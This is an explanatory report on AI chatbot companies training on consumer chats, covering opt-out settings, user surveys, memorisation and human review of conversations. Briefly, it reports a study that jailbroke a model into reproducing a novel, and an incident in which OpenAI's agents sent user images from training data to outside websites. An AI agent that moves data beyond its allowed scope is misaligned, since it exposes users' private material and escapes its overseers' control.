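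Consumer guides from late September 2026 describe much the same position. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide, says that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok use chats for training by default, and that Meta's rules differ by country. James's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (2026) includes Meta AI among the services that collect conversations to improve their answers. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) says that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

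| Service | Does it train on consumer chats by default? | Exceptions and limits | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes, including on paid consumer plans | temporary chats | OpenAI, March 2026; Begeek, September 2026 |
| Gemini | yes, while Keep Activity is on | temporary chats | Christakis, February 2026; Begeek, September 2026 |
| Claude | yes, including on paid consumer plans | incognito chats | Christakis, February 2026; Begeek, September 2026 |
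| Copilot | yes | signed-in users under 18; contents of uploaded files | King and colleagues, May 2025; Begeek, September 2026 |
| Meta AI | yes in the policies of May 2025; rules vary by country | people in the EU can object | King and colleagues, May 2025; Begeek, September 2026 |
| Grok | yes | private chats | Christakis, February 2026; Begeek, September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | unclear, though the policy allows it | a right to opt out, with no clear instructions | Christakis, February 2026 |

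The exceptions for Copilot are the oldest entries in the table, and Microsoft may have changed them since.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike the other companies, promised not to train its generative models on a consumer's chats unless the user had explicitly reported the material to it. Christakis says this promise had become a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy.

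On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would begin training on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, through those plans. Like the longer storage period, the change applied only to new and resumed chats. Existing users had until 28 September to decide whether to allow this. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

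Anthropic said the chats would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This is plausible, because a classifier has to learn what harmless conversations about dangerous subjects look like, such as a nurse discussing overdoses or a novelist discussing murder. Anthropic also said future models would get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It didn't mention competition, but its rivals were already training on their customers' chats, and King and colleagues describe an industry that had nearly run out of English text to collect from the web.

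Critics objected to the new default more than to training itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had explicitly enabled it, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). The new policy treated accepting the terms without turning the switch off as agreement. Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used", although they could already allow it. Mireshghallah and Li call the change a reversal of Anthropic's "privacy-first stance".

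Christakis criticizes the link between the setting and longer storage more harshly than the setting itself. The setting is one of the more visible in the comparison because new users see it when they sign up. Anthropic is also unusually precise about what opting out doesn't cover. Still, people who had picked Claude for its old promise had about six weeks to notice that it was ending. None of these companies' consumer terms prevent a similar change to another default. In its July 2026 update, Anthropic said that users could still control whether it trains on their conversations.

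### Why business accounts are exempt

Anthropic, like OpenAI, exempts business customers from training by default. Its 2025 policy change did not apply to its products for companies, governments and education, or to developers who connect to its models directly. King and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry.

Hospitals and law firms have to keep patient and client records confidential, so they can't easily buy a tool whose maker reuses them. Other companies fear that reuse of their data would help competitors. Mireshghallah and Li list an incident in which Samsung employees leaked proprietary data by entering it into ChatGPT. Businesses also have lawyers who read contracts before they are signed, and large businesses can take their spending to another provider. Individuals have to accept the standard terms or not use the service.

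King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default, but the type of contract matters more than payment. Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max are still in the lower tier. If a freelance programmer repairs a client's software using Claude Code on a Pro plan, consumer terms apply, and Anthropic may train on the client's code unless she has turned training off. The client would have been protected if it had bought the tool itself under a business contract.

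The exemption also weakens any claim that a chatbot has to learn from its users' conversations to serve them, because business customers get good answers from the same companies without contributing theirs. It suggests that companies accept confidentiality as a serious concern, at least when the customer can bargain. Under these defaults, a private person's chat about a divorce has less protection than a business's memo about office furniture, though the chat is usually more sensitive. Some of what businesses want to protect, however, is commercial know-how, which most private people don't have.

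### Whether companies should train on chats

The strongest argument for using real chats is that contractors can't invent them convincingly. Real users misspell words, leave out the important fact, change the subject and return to a question a week later. They also reveal needs the developers hadn't thought of. OpenAI says that exposure to real-world problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. King and colleagues report that Microsoft has argued that a wide range of conversations helps Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. A model that learns from people in small language communities may serve them better than one trained mainly on American text.

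Neither company gives a figure for how much the chats help, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the risk. Anthropic built successful models before it began training on ordinary consumer chats, which suggests that the chats are useful but not essential. King and colleagues also point to Apple, which said in July 2024 that it didn't use its users' data to train its AI.

The first objection to training on chats by default is that users who leave the setting on haven't necessarily agreed to it. Most people leave defaults alone, especially when a setting has no visible effect on the product. King and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's label for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think plays on users' guilt. The label accurately describes the benefit but omits the downside. Users also can't consent for the other people they mention in a chat, such as the island teacher's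 mother-in-law, who never agreed to let OpenAI learn from her stroke.

Under another principle, *purpose limitation*, an organisation should use personal data only for the purpose for which it was collected. The man typed his symptoms to get advice. A defender of training could reply that improving the chatbot is part of the same purpose, much as a spam filter improves by learning from mail. But the filter can do little with the mail except sort other mail, while a chatbot's model will write text for strangers on any subject.

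King and colleagues want lawmakers to require companies to ask users before training on their chats, and never to include children by default. This would reduce the amount of data and might make it less representative, since people who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. But chats shared with consent would also provide every benefit the companies claim, so those benefits are a better reason for asking people than for treating silence as consent. A company that wants more data could ask again after an especially useful conversation and show the user exactly what it would keep.

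### Whether a model can repeat a private chat

People who dislike having their chats used for training often fear that the chatbot will repeat their words to someone else, and models can repeat some of their training text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted memorised text from the public version of ChatGPT, despite safety training meant to prevent this. In November 2025, a German court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its model had memorised song lyrics.

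In an early 2026 study described by Christakis, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale gave a model the opening of a well-known book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. In some cases they made many attempts and kept the best. Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with high accuracy, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of a novel, but only after the researchers jailbroke it with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Companies have since replaced all three models, so the percentages don't describe today's products, but they show that the safeguards on last year's major commercial chatbots could fail on a large scale.

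These numbers are much weaker evidence about private chats. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while a chat usually appears only once. The researchers also knew how each book began and could compare the output with the original. A stranger who wanted the man's chat would have to guess its opening words, and if the model produced a message about headaches on an island, the stranger couldn't tell whether it was real or invented. Christakis notes that some extraction methods don't require knowing the training text in advance, but adds that there appear to be few publicly documented cases of mainstream chatbots revealing identifiable private chats.

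A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. If a novelist pastes the same unpublished chapter into forty chats for comments, the chapter could appear in that data forty times. Companies can remove duplicates before training, which greatly reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it, and this process may miss lightly revised copies.

No public experiment has measured how often a large chatbot repeats the consumer chats it was trained on. Outsiders can't run one because they don't have the chats. The companies could plant invented secrets in their training data, as Google did with Smart Compose, and publish how many the chatbot repeats. Christakis similarly recommends that companies publish their safeguards and the remaining risk.

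For now, users who ask the chatbots themselves get answers that are hard to use. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five services how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would reach other users. Every reply first called the risk very low or negligible, then acknowledged that training could carry ideas into later answers. ChatGPT's reply rated the risk higher for an original framework or a newly coined term. DeepSeek's reply advised users to assume that others might read anything they type. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' practices, so these replies are evidence only of what chatbots tell users.

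Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers worry too much about memorisation. They examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection against leaks of chats. Less than 8% covered other dangers, such as AI agents that pass on private data or models that infer personal facts from harmless-looking text.

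The leak at OpenAI supports their point about agents. On 25 September 2026 the company disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents put the images on image-hosting sites under unlisted links, and that OpenAI had most of them taken down. OpenAI declined to say whether any of the images identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

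The agents passed on copies that OpenAI held for training, so this didn't require a model to have memorised anything. The copies came from users who hadn't opted out. Opting out would have kept a user's pictures out of the data the agents sent, but it can't guarantee that a chat will never leak, because OpenAI still stores the original.

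## Opt-out controls and what users know about them

The users whose images leaked from OpenAI in September 2026 hadn't turned training off. Some may have been happy to contribute, but others may not have known they could refuse. Opting out is much easier in ChatGPT than it was in 2023, though it still doesn't cover everything a user might expect.

### From one switch to two

In April 2023, OpenAI added a Chat History & Training setting to ChatGPT. Turning it off kept new conversations out of both training and the user's history. OpenAI still stored them for up to 30 days to check for abuse and could train on older conversations, according to a report by The Verge copied on Techyes. Someone using ChatGPT to plan a house move over several weeks could keep new conversations in their history only by letting OpenAI train on them.

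For a while, opting out had even greater drawbacks. In *ChatGPT bug (Oct 4)*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's community forum, people who had turned history off complained that ChatGPT wiped their current conversation after a short pause. One person lost a chat while typing. Another wrote that the change "essentially forces everyone to allow their data to be used for training purposes". These users didn't know whether OpenAI had done it on purpose.

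Users could refuse training and keep their chat history by sending a request through OpenAI's privacy portal, a separate website, but few people knew about it. In May 2024, OpenAI put the same choice in ChatGPT's settings for free and paying users, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*. Beebom had earlier written that losing the history "feels punitive", which seems fair because the portal already let users opt out without losing it.

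Li (2025), in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy*, describes making users give up functionality for privacy as a dark pattern, an interface that steers people towards the choice that suits the company. By then OpenAI had removed that trade-off from ChatGPT's main setting. Li also complains that the more flexible control is hard to find, and this still applies because users have to look for it in a submenu.

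### The controls in late 2026

ChatGPT's opt-out switch is called "Improve the model for everyone" and is under Data controls in the settings. It is on by default for personal accounts, including Plus and Pro. Turning it off doesn't delete or hide any chats, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026. The choice applies on the web and on phones for users who are signed in, but the browser stores it for those who aren't, so they have to make it again in another browser.

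The switch does not cover everything. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own control for sharing data. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on additional material from the user's programming environment, and neither the main switch nor the portal changes it. OpenAI also runs a programme called Daybreak for sensitive work such as cybersecurity. It may train on content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen its safeguards against misuse.

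The portal still exists alongside the switch in ChatGPT. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the developer Edoardo Contente worried that using only one of the two controls might not be enough. OpenAI's Thomas Sottiaux called this "flatly false" and said that either was sufficient. He was right about ChatGPT conversations, but the two controls haven't always covered the same products. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's page, a portal request also applied to Sora, OpenAI's video tool, but the switch in ChatGPT didn't.

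To refuse training, Gemini users still have to turn off Keep Activity and lose saved history and some connected apps. ChatGPT worked in much the same way in 2023. If users later turn the setting back on, Gemini regains access to the apps they had previously connected. Even with the setting off, Google can create anonymised data from chats and use it to improve its services. Google set out these rules in documents dated March and May 2026.

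Google doesn't use people's audio, or the video and screens they share in live conversations with Gemini, to improve its services unless they allow it. It could also ask for permission before training on text.

Claude users can opt out of training by turning off "Help Improve Claude" in the privacy settings, according to Solanasis' *AI Training Opt-Out Guide*. This doesn't affect their chat history. Copilot also lets people refuse training and keep their history, according to a guide by The Verge that Techyes reproduces. Its switches are on the Privacy page of the user's account.

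King and colleagues examined policies in 2025 and found no general opt-out switch for Meta AI. Christakis found weaknesses in the opt-outs for Grok and DeepSeek.

| Service | Where to refuse training | What the user loses | What refusing doesn't stop | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings, Data controls; or the privacy portal | nothing | use of rated conversations and Daybreak sessions | late 2026 |
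| Gemini | Gemini Apps Activity | saved history and some connected apps | use of chats sent with feedback; creation of anonymised data | March and May 2026 |
| Claude | Settings, Privacy | nothing | use of feedback and of chats flagged by safety software | August 2025 to July 2026 |
| Copilot | account page, Privacy | nothing | unclear | undated guide by The Verge |
| Grok | privacy settings | unclear | use of rated conversations | February 2026 |
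| Meta AI | no general control; people in the EU can object | does not apply | does not apply | May 2025 |
| DeepSeek | unclear | unclear | unclear | February 2026 |

Because OpenAI's and Google's promises cover only new chats, turning the setting off today may leave last year's chats available for training. A user who wants to keep those older chats out of future models also has to delete them.

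ChatGPT's safety features may use limited context from earlier chats in rare, high-risk situations, and users can't turn this off, according to Notebookcheck. This is easier to justify than training on chats, because the context is used to help the user rather than to improve the product for everyone. For example, a person who hints at suicide in one chat and asks about medicines in the next may need a more careful answer.

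### When feedback overrides a refusal

If a user who has turned off training in ChatGPT clicks thumbs-down on a response, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. Suppose the man with the headaches has turned off training and spent two months in one conversation, discussing his symptoms, his medication and the strain on his marriage. ChatGPT then gives him the wrong dose for a painkiller, and he clicks thumbs-down. OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including what he wrote about his marriage. If he had asked about the painkiller in a new chat, his thumbs-down would have allowed OpenAI to use only that chat.

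When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects the comment and the user's chats from the previous 24 hours. Trained staff may read this material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technology. For example, if a user uploads a bank letter in the morning and sends feedback about a poor recipe that evening, Google collects the letter too.

OpenAI and Google need some context to interpret a thumbs-down, including the reply it refers to. But OpenAI doesn't need two months of conversation to correct a dose, nor does Google need a bank letter to correct a recipe. Before users submit feedback, the companies could show them what will be sent and offer to send only the last question and answer. The companies would lose some useful context, but they would no longer treat a complaint about one answer as permission to use everything around it.

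Even after a user has refused training, rating a ChatGPT reply can release months-old text for training, though only from one conversation. Feedback on Gemini can include unrelated chats from the past day. Users of either service can avoid this by not rating replies or sending feedback.

### Temporary and locked chats

A temporary chat lets users opt out of training for one conversation without changing their general settings. It suits someone who is happy to share questions about recipes and work but not about a rash. But users have to choose it before they start typing, and a conversation that begins with a recipe can turn into one about an eating disorder.

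On 27 August 2026, OpenAI changed temporary chats in ChatGPT, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. By default, these chats now ignore the user's memories, custom instructions and plugins (which connect ChatGPT to other services). A user can choose a personalised version at the start, but can't switch versions later. Two days after the announcement, Notebookcheck (2026) found both options on a free account in Germany.

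Users can also now save a temporary chat to their history, which makes it an ordinary chat covered by the general training setting. If someone asks about their headaches in a temporary chat and then saves it, OpenAI may train on the conversation unless they have turned training off. Many people will probably think they are only keeping a copy for themselves, not changing what OpenAI may do with the text.

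Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026, could cause a similar misunderstanding. A locked chat disappears from the normal history and search, and opening it requires a PIN or the device's security check. Locking the chat protects it from a partner or child who picks up the phone, but doesn't change whether OpenAI can train on it. Archiving a chat doesn't affect training either.

### Reports of the setting switching back on

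On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, reported that ChatGPT's training switch had turned itself back on. The person who started the thread had turned it off and "made a careful note of when I did it". Another had turned it off the week before and found it on again that morning. A third noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, including some in the European Union, said their switches had stayed off for months or years.

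An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy and goes "well beyond" its legal obligations, but didn't explain the reports. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI had turned the settings on deliberately. It suggests that some choices may be lost when the app updates, the account changes or a subscription ends.

The thread can't show how common the problem is, because people who find a setting changed are much more likely to post than people who find it unchanged. Some may also have misremembered what they chose, checked a different account, or used a browser that had never stored their choice. The careful note is harder to dismiss. Even a rare fault would matter, because OpenAI could train on chats that users thought they had protected.

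OpenAI could settle such disputes by showing each user when their training setting changed and what changed it. On 25 September it introduced a similar history for account security, which lists sign-ins and changes to settings such as passkeys, with the time and device. The Privacy Center it launched four days earlier mainly brings together explanations and links to existing settings.

### A mathematician's chats

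Users also can't find out what happened to the chats they wrote before opting out. In September 2026, the mathematician Andreas Thom asked OpenAI to show that it hadn't used its users' unpublished work to improve its models. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced ten mathematical results, one of them in Thom's branch of algebra. It acknowledged that this result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and a colleague, Gábor Kun. Thom and his colleagues had talked to ChatGPT before the announcement, and he was struck by how well OpenAI had mastered methods that weren't the most obvious approach to the problem.

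The mathematician Andreas Thom wrote to two OpenAI researchers, but he said their answer covered only direct access to his chats, not training. OpenAI had already said that its researchers and agents didn't see other mathematicians' work before it was public. It also said it couldn't completely rule out that de-identified data from people's use of its products had helped improve its models. These details come from InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge.

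None of this shows that Thom's chats contributed to the result. OpenAI's model could have learned the methods from published papers, including his. But Thom reportedly didn't opt out until late June, so OpenAI's rules would have allowed it to train on his earlier chats. He also objects that removing a name from a chat doesn't remove the mathematical idea. For a researcher, the idea may be the only sensitive part.

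### Was Anthropic's pop-up an opt-in?

Existing users eventually had to answer Anthropic's 2025 pop-up to keep using Claude. Anthropic described it as a choice to "allow" the use of their data, which sounds like an *opt-in*, where data is used only if the user agrees. TechCrunch, in a headline listed in the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026), instead told users to "opt out or share your chats for AI training".

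Ignoring the pop-up didn't count as agreement. Accepting the new terms without touching the switch did, because it was already on.

Anthropic's pop-up was an opt-out with an unusually visible notice. People often click whatever dismisses a pop-up covering the page they want to use, and here that click allowed training, even if the user hadn't made a decision about it. Anthropic's defence is that nobody could miss the question, which is reasonable, since OpenAI's users can go for years without opening the menu that contains theirs. But Anthropic could have given users a real choice by still requiring an answer and offering two equal buttons, one to allow training and one to refuse it.

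### What users know

In the largest of the recent surveys, most regular chatbot users didn't know that companies could use their data for training or that they could opt out. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults, a sample that matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers analysed answers from 906 of these regular users.

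The survey ran in June and July 2024, before the publicity around Anthropic's change and the disputes of 2026, so awareness may have risen since. The participants belonged to an online survey panel and probably know more about technology than most people, which would make awareness in the general population lower than in the survey.

About half of the regular users said they removed sensitive details before sending a message, and most said they didn't share sensitive data, though a few had typed in passwords. People are probably less careful than they reported, since few would remember every name in the emails they had pasted into a chatbot.

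In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American adults who used ChatGPT to rate the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information. Of the respondents, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered chats more sensitive than emails but less so than text messages and phone calls. On average, they didn't expect their chats to stay private. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% had discussed personal finances, and 27% had used it for mental health support.

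Their worries may still be sincere. A person who can't afford a specialist may dislike the privacy risk but think the answer is worth it. Some may also have assumed that they could protect themselves only by not using ChatGPT anymore.

Tran and colleagues also tested what would make sharing acceptable. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, whether the user had given consent, and whether software had removed identifying information. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100, which produced 9,000 ratings.

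Who received the conversations, and for what purpose, made no detectable difference to people's ratings. They rated a hospital much like a large technology company, and training future AI models much like fighting terrorism. Three safeguards did affect the ratings: telling people about the collection, making the conversations anonymous, and removing identifying details. Asking for consent in advance scored only slightly better than telling people afterwards, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

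Tran and colleagues conclude that people care most about these safeguards, but the effects were small. Their statistical model gives a predicted rating for a baseline scenario in which a hospital receives the chats with all the safeguards in place:

with all three safeguards: 41.4

without them: 41.4 − 4.2 − 1.4 − 2.0 = 33.8

Together, the three safeguards raised the rating by less than 8 points out of 100, leaving it below the neutral midpoint of 50. A simpler reading is that people disliked having their chats shared at all, and the safeguards made them dislike it slightly less. Some of the null results may also come from fatigue, since by the twentieth nearly identical paragraph a participant may no longer notice whether the recipient is a hospital or an insurer. The scenarios describe sharing chats with someone else, so they don't directly measure what people think of OpenAI training on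 chats it already holds.

Participants were even less willing to connect their email. On a similar scale, they rated their willingness to let a chatbot read their email at 17 out of 100 in return for more personal answers, and 25 in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Sensitivity alone doesn't explain this, because they had rated emails as less sensitive than chats. An inbox also holds years of messages from others, which people may feel aren't theirs to give away.

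Some users want to check what companies do with their chats. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots that respond with apparent empathy, about half of the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations. One asked for independent checks that companies delete chats when they promise to, and a few wanted automatic deletion. Another participant wanted to lock some conversations so that they stayed private "no matter what". OpenAI lets users lock chats, but the lock only keeps out other people who use the device.

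### Showing the setting while people type

If people don't know about a setting, a company can show it to them when it matters. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tried this with ten computer science students. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and gave the students ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising text, with names, addresses and other personal details embedded in the material. They didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy.

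In the first one-hour session, the students used the copy as it was, concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing certain personal details. It highlighted the details and offered to delete them, replace them with invented ones or make them less specific. It also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's own settings for training and memory.

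The students became more aware of the training opt-out and used it more. They also protected details that the panel was designed to ignore, such as health information, so they weren't just accepting its suggestions. With such a panel, a user pasting in a neurologist's letter would see the reminder in time to act on it.

Ten computer science students can't show how the public would react, but if future programmers overlook the setting, other people probably do too. Every student used the panel in the second session, so some of the change could have come from practice or guessing what the study was about. A real panel might lose its effect after a few weeks, as cookie banners have for many people.

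*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of the same kind of panel, reports that seven participants became more cautious about what they send to chatbots. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". This shows what people intended just after using the panel. A longer study would be needed to find out whether they stayed cautious.

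### How many people refuse

The chatbot companies don't appear to publish how many users turn training off, but OpenAI does count formal privacy requests. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 requests for a copy of personal data and 751,976 requests for deletion from users worldwide in 2024. Tran and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. The 2024 deletion requests amount to about one for every 530 of those users.

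This is a poor estimate of how many people refuse training, because deleting personal data is a much bigger step than turning off a switch, and one person can make more than one request. It does show that hundreds of thousands of people will act to protect their privacy when they find a way, though they are a tiny share of the total.

A low opt-out rate wouldn't show that users approve of training, because users who don't know they can opt out haven't made a deliberate choice. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, fewer than half of regular users knew. Suppose 40% of users know about the setting and half of them turn training off. The opt-out rate is then 20%, but it doesn't measure what the other 60% would have wanted. To measure that, a company could show a random group of new users two equal buttons, with neither preselected, and compare their answers with those of users who get the usual default.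 The companies could easily run this experiment, but they have a commercial reason not to publish the result.

### Compared with the controls for email and documents

Email services haven't always given users better controls than chatbots do. Until 2017, people with free Gmail accounts couldn't keep using the service if they refused ad scanning. Microsoft's 2013 poll suggested that most Americans didn't know about such scanning or didn't believe it happened, a problem similar to chatbot users not knowing about training.

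People who don't want Gmail, Word or Excel to analyse their text have to give up tools such as Smart Compose or translation. Gmail users can't keep Smart Compose while stopping Google from using their content to improve it. ChatGPT's opt-out switch is better in this respect, because users can refuse training and keep everything else.

ChatGPT's training setting has wider effects than Gmail's smart features setting. People who never change their settings may help train a model used by more than a billion people if they use ChatGPT, or improve an autocomplete tool if they use Gmail. Gmail's smart features are also off by default in some places, including the European Economic Area.

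People used to reporting problems in Gmail, where they don't have to include any emails, may not realise how much of a conversation they share with OpenAI when they click thumbs-down in ChatGPT.

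## When employees and contractors read what users wrote

Software processes every message in Gmail and Outlook, but Google and Microsoft employees don't normally read them. Google said in July 2018 that its staff read a user's Gmail only if the user asks them to and consents, or if they need to for security, such as to investigate a bug or abuse. Yahoo allows more, since its employees may look at some commercial emails after software has removed identifying details. Chatbot companies, by contrast, routinely have people read ordinary private conversations to improve their products.

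### When people did read private email

In 2012 Microsoft searched a French blogger's Hotmail account without going to court. The blogger had obtained unreleased Windows software, and Microsoft wanted to know who had leaked it. Its investigators found messages from an employee, Alex Kibkalo. The public learned of the search in March 2014, when American prosecutors charged Kibkalo.

Microsoft's terms let it look inside accounts to protect its property, and it argued that courts don't issue orders allowing a company to search its own computers. Microsoft may have been right about the law, but this left it to judge whether its own suspicions justified reading a customer's mail when it was also the victim. The search was also awkward for Microsoft because it had accused Google of "going through" people's mail only a year earlier.

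Microsoft first promised that an outside lawyer, a former federal judge, would review the evidence before any similar search. About a week later it gave up such searches and said it would refer these cases to law enforcement. The second promise was much stronger because police need a court's permission to read someone's mail, while a search reviewed by Microsoft's own adviser would not have required it.

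In July 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees of some outside app developers had read Gmail users' messages. Gmail users can give outside apps access to their inboxes, for example to sort receipts or compare prices. Employees at Return Path, which analysed email for marketers, read about 8,000 messages to correct software that was mistaking personal mail for commercial mail. At Edison Software, which made an email app, two engineers read messages from hundreds of users, with identifying details removed, and marked whether the app's suggested replies made sense.

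Both developers said their user agreements covered this, but neither had asked users for specific permission. Edison said it had since stopped. Google later tightened its rules for apps with access to Gmail and limited when people could read the messages.

Edison's engineers did almost the same job as today's chatbot reviewers, who read a real person's message and judge the software's reply to it.

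### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Cox, who writes for the news site 404 Media, had seen leaked internal documents and some of the users' prompts. The contractors can see whole conversations, but not usernames.

*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the steps in the guide OpenAI gives reviewers. The reviewer reads the user's prompt and writes a short summary of what the person seems to want. The reviewer then examines four replies to that prompt, marks at least three passages in each, and explains why they work or fail. Each reply gets a grade from 1 (unusable) to 7 (could hardly be better).

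If OpenAI selected the chat of the man with the headaches, a contractor would read about his symptoms and perhaps his marriage, note that he wants to know whether to see a doctor, and comment on a dozen or more passages of advice. This takes much closer reading than checking a message for spam.

Reviewers mostly grade how ChatGPT writes, looking for flattery, condescension, too many emojis and stock "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). They don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it mustn't claim to know how the user feels or begin a tip with "as a chef". One reviewer called the work, which reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often conflicted. If the instructions did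 conflict, OpenAI may be getting less consistent ratings than it hopes.

Nobody has published the number of conversations reviewers read. As a rough estimate, if 300 contractors each read 20 conversations a day for 250 days a year, they would read 1.5 million a year, or one for every 800 of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI counted in September 2026. A particular person's chance of having a chat read would be small, unless OpenAI favours the kind of chat that person writes. Reviewers would still read many conversations that the writers thought were private.

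The report doesn't distinguish between kinds of account. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) reasons that business chats are probably not included, because the project supports training and OpenAI doesn't train on business content by default. Cornelißen notes that nobody has confirmed this.

### What reviewers can still see

Before a conversation reaches a contractor, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, its software for removing personal details. The filter masks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It is meant to leave public information visible, so it should mask a neighbour's name but may leave a president's.

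On a standard test, the public version found about 98% of the personal details, and about 94% of what it masked was in fact personal, according to OpenAI. These are good results for software that has to work quickly on enormous amounts of text. But a long conversation gives it many chances to miss something. If a chat contains ten personal details, and the filter catches each with a probability of 98% regardless of the others, the chance that it catches all ten is

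0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of such chats would reach the reviewer with at least one detail showing.

Real chats could be easier or harder to filter than the test. On one specialised set of texts, the filter's combined score was only 54%, but it rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the filter further on similar material. OpenAI uses its own adapted version internally, so neither figure applies exactly to Project Lily. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers, may mask too little in short texts, and "is not an anonymization tool".

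The filter also leaves in details about illnesses, jobs and family relationships, because its eight categories don't cover them. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks the names, contact details, launch date and file number in a work email, but a reader can still tell that the company is about to launch a product. In the man's chat, it could remove his neurologist's name and phone number but leave the whole story of his illness. A reviewer needs that story to judge the advice, so a filter that removed everything sensitive would make judging it impossible.

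Contractors also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories about the user above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Tech Times UK reports that it can also include hobbies and personal background.

This weakens the protection that hiding usernames provides. A recipe request may reveal nothing about its author, but a summary above it might mention that the author teaches chemistry, lives on an island and has been asking about headaches. OpenAI has a reason to include the summary, since a reviewer can't tell whether a personalised reply is good without knowing what information ChatGPT had about the person. That reason doesn't apply when the reviewer's task is to count emojis.

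### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta's contractors described a similar problem a year earlier. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, summarises Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed chats with Meta's AI. They worked through the outside platforms Alignerr and Outlier, and said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users wrote to the chatbot as if to a friend or romantic partner and sent selfies or explicit photos.

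Four people's accounts can't show how often this happened. Their most useful evidence is that unredacted personal data was, they said, more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies. Meta replied that it intentionally limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle personal information they come across. It also confirmed that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information. Personalised chatbots therefore create the same difficulty at Meta as at OpenAI, because reviewers have to know something about the user to judge the reply.

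Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's replies are poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Some reviewers work for outside companies. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to those companies, but Google doesn't promise in its notice to remove names from the text. It may keep the chat for up to three years, along with details such as the user's language, type of device and location.

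Reviewers may read words that nobody meant to send. Gemini can start listening by mistake when a noise resembles "Hey Google", and Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce such mistakes. Google lists this as one purpose of human review but doesn't say how many accidental recordings people check.

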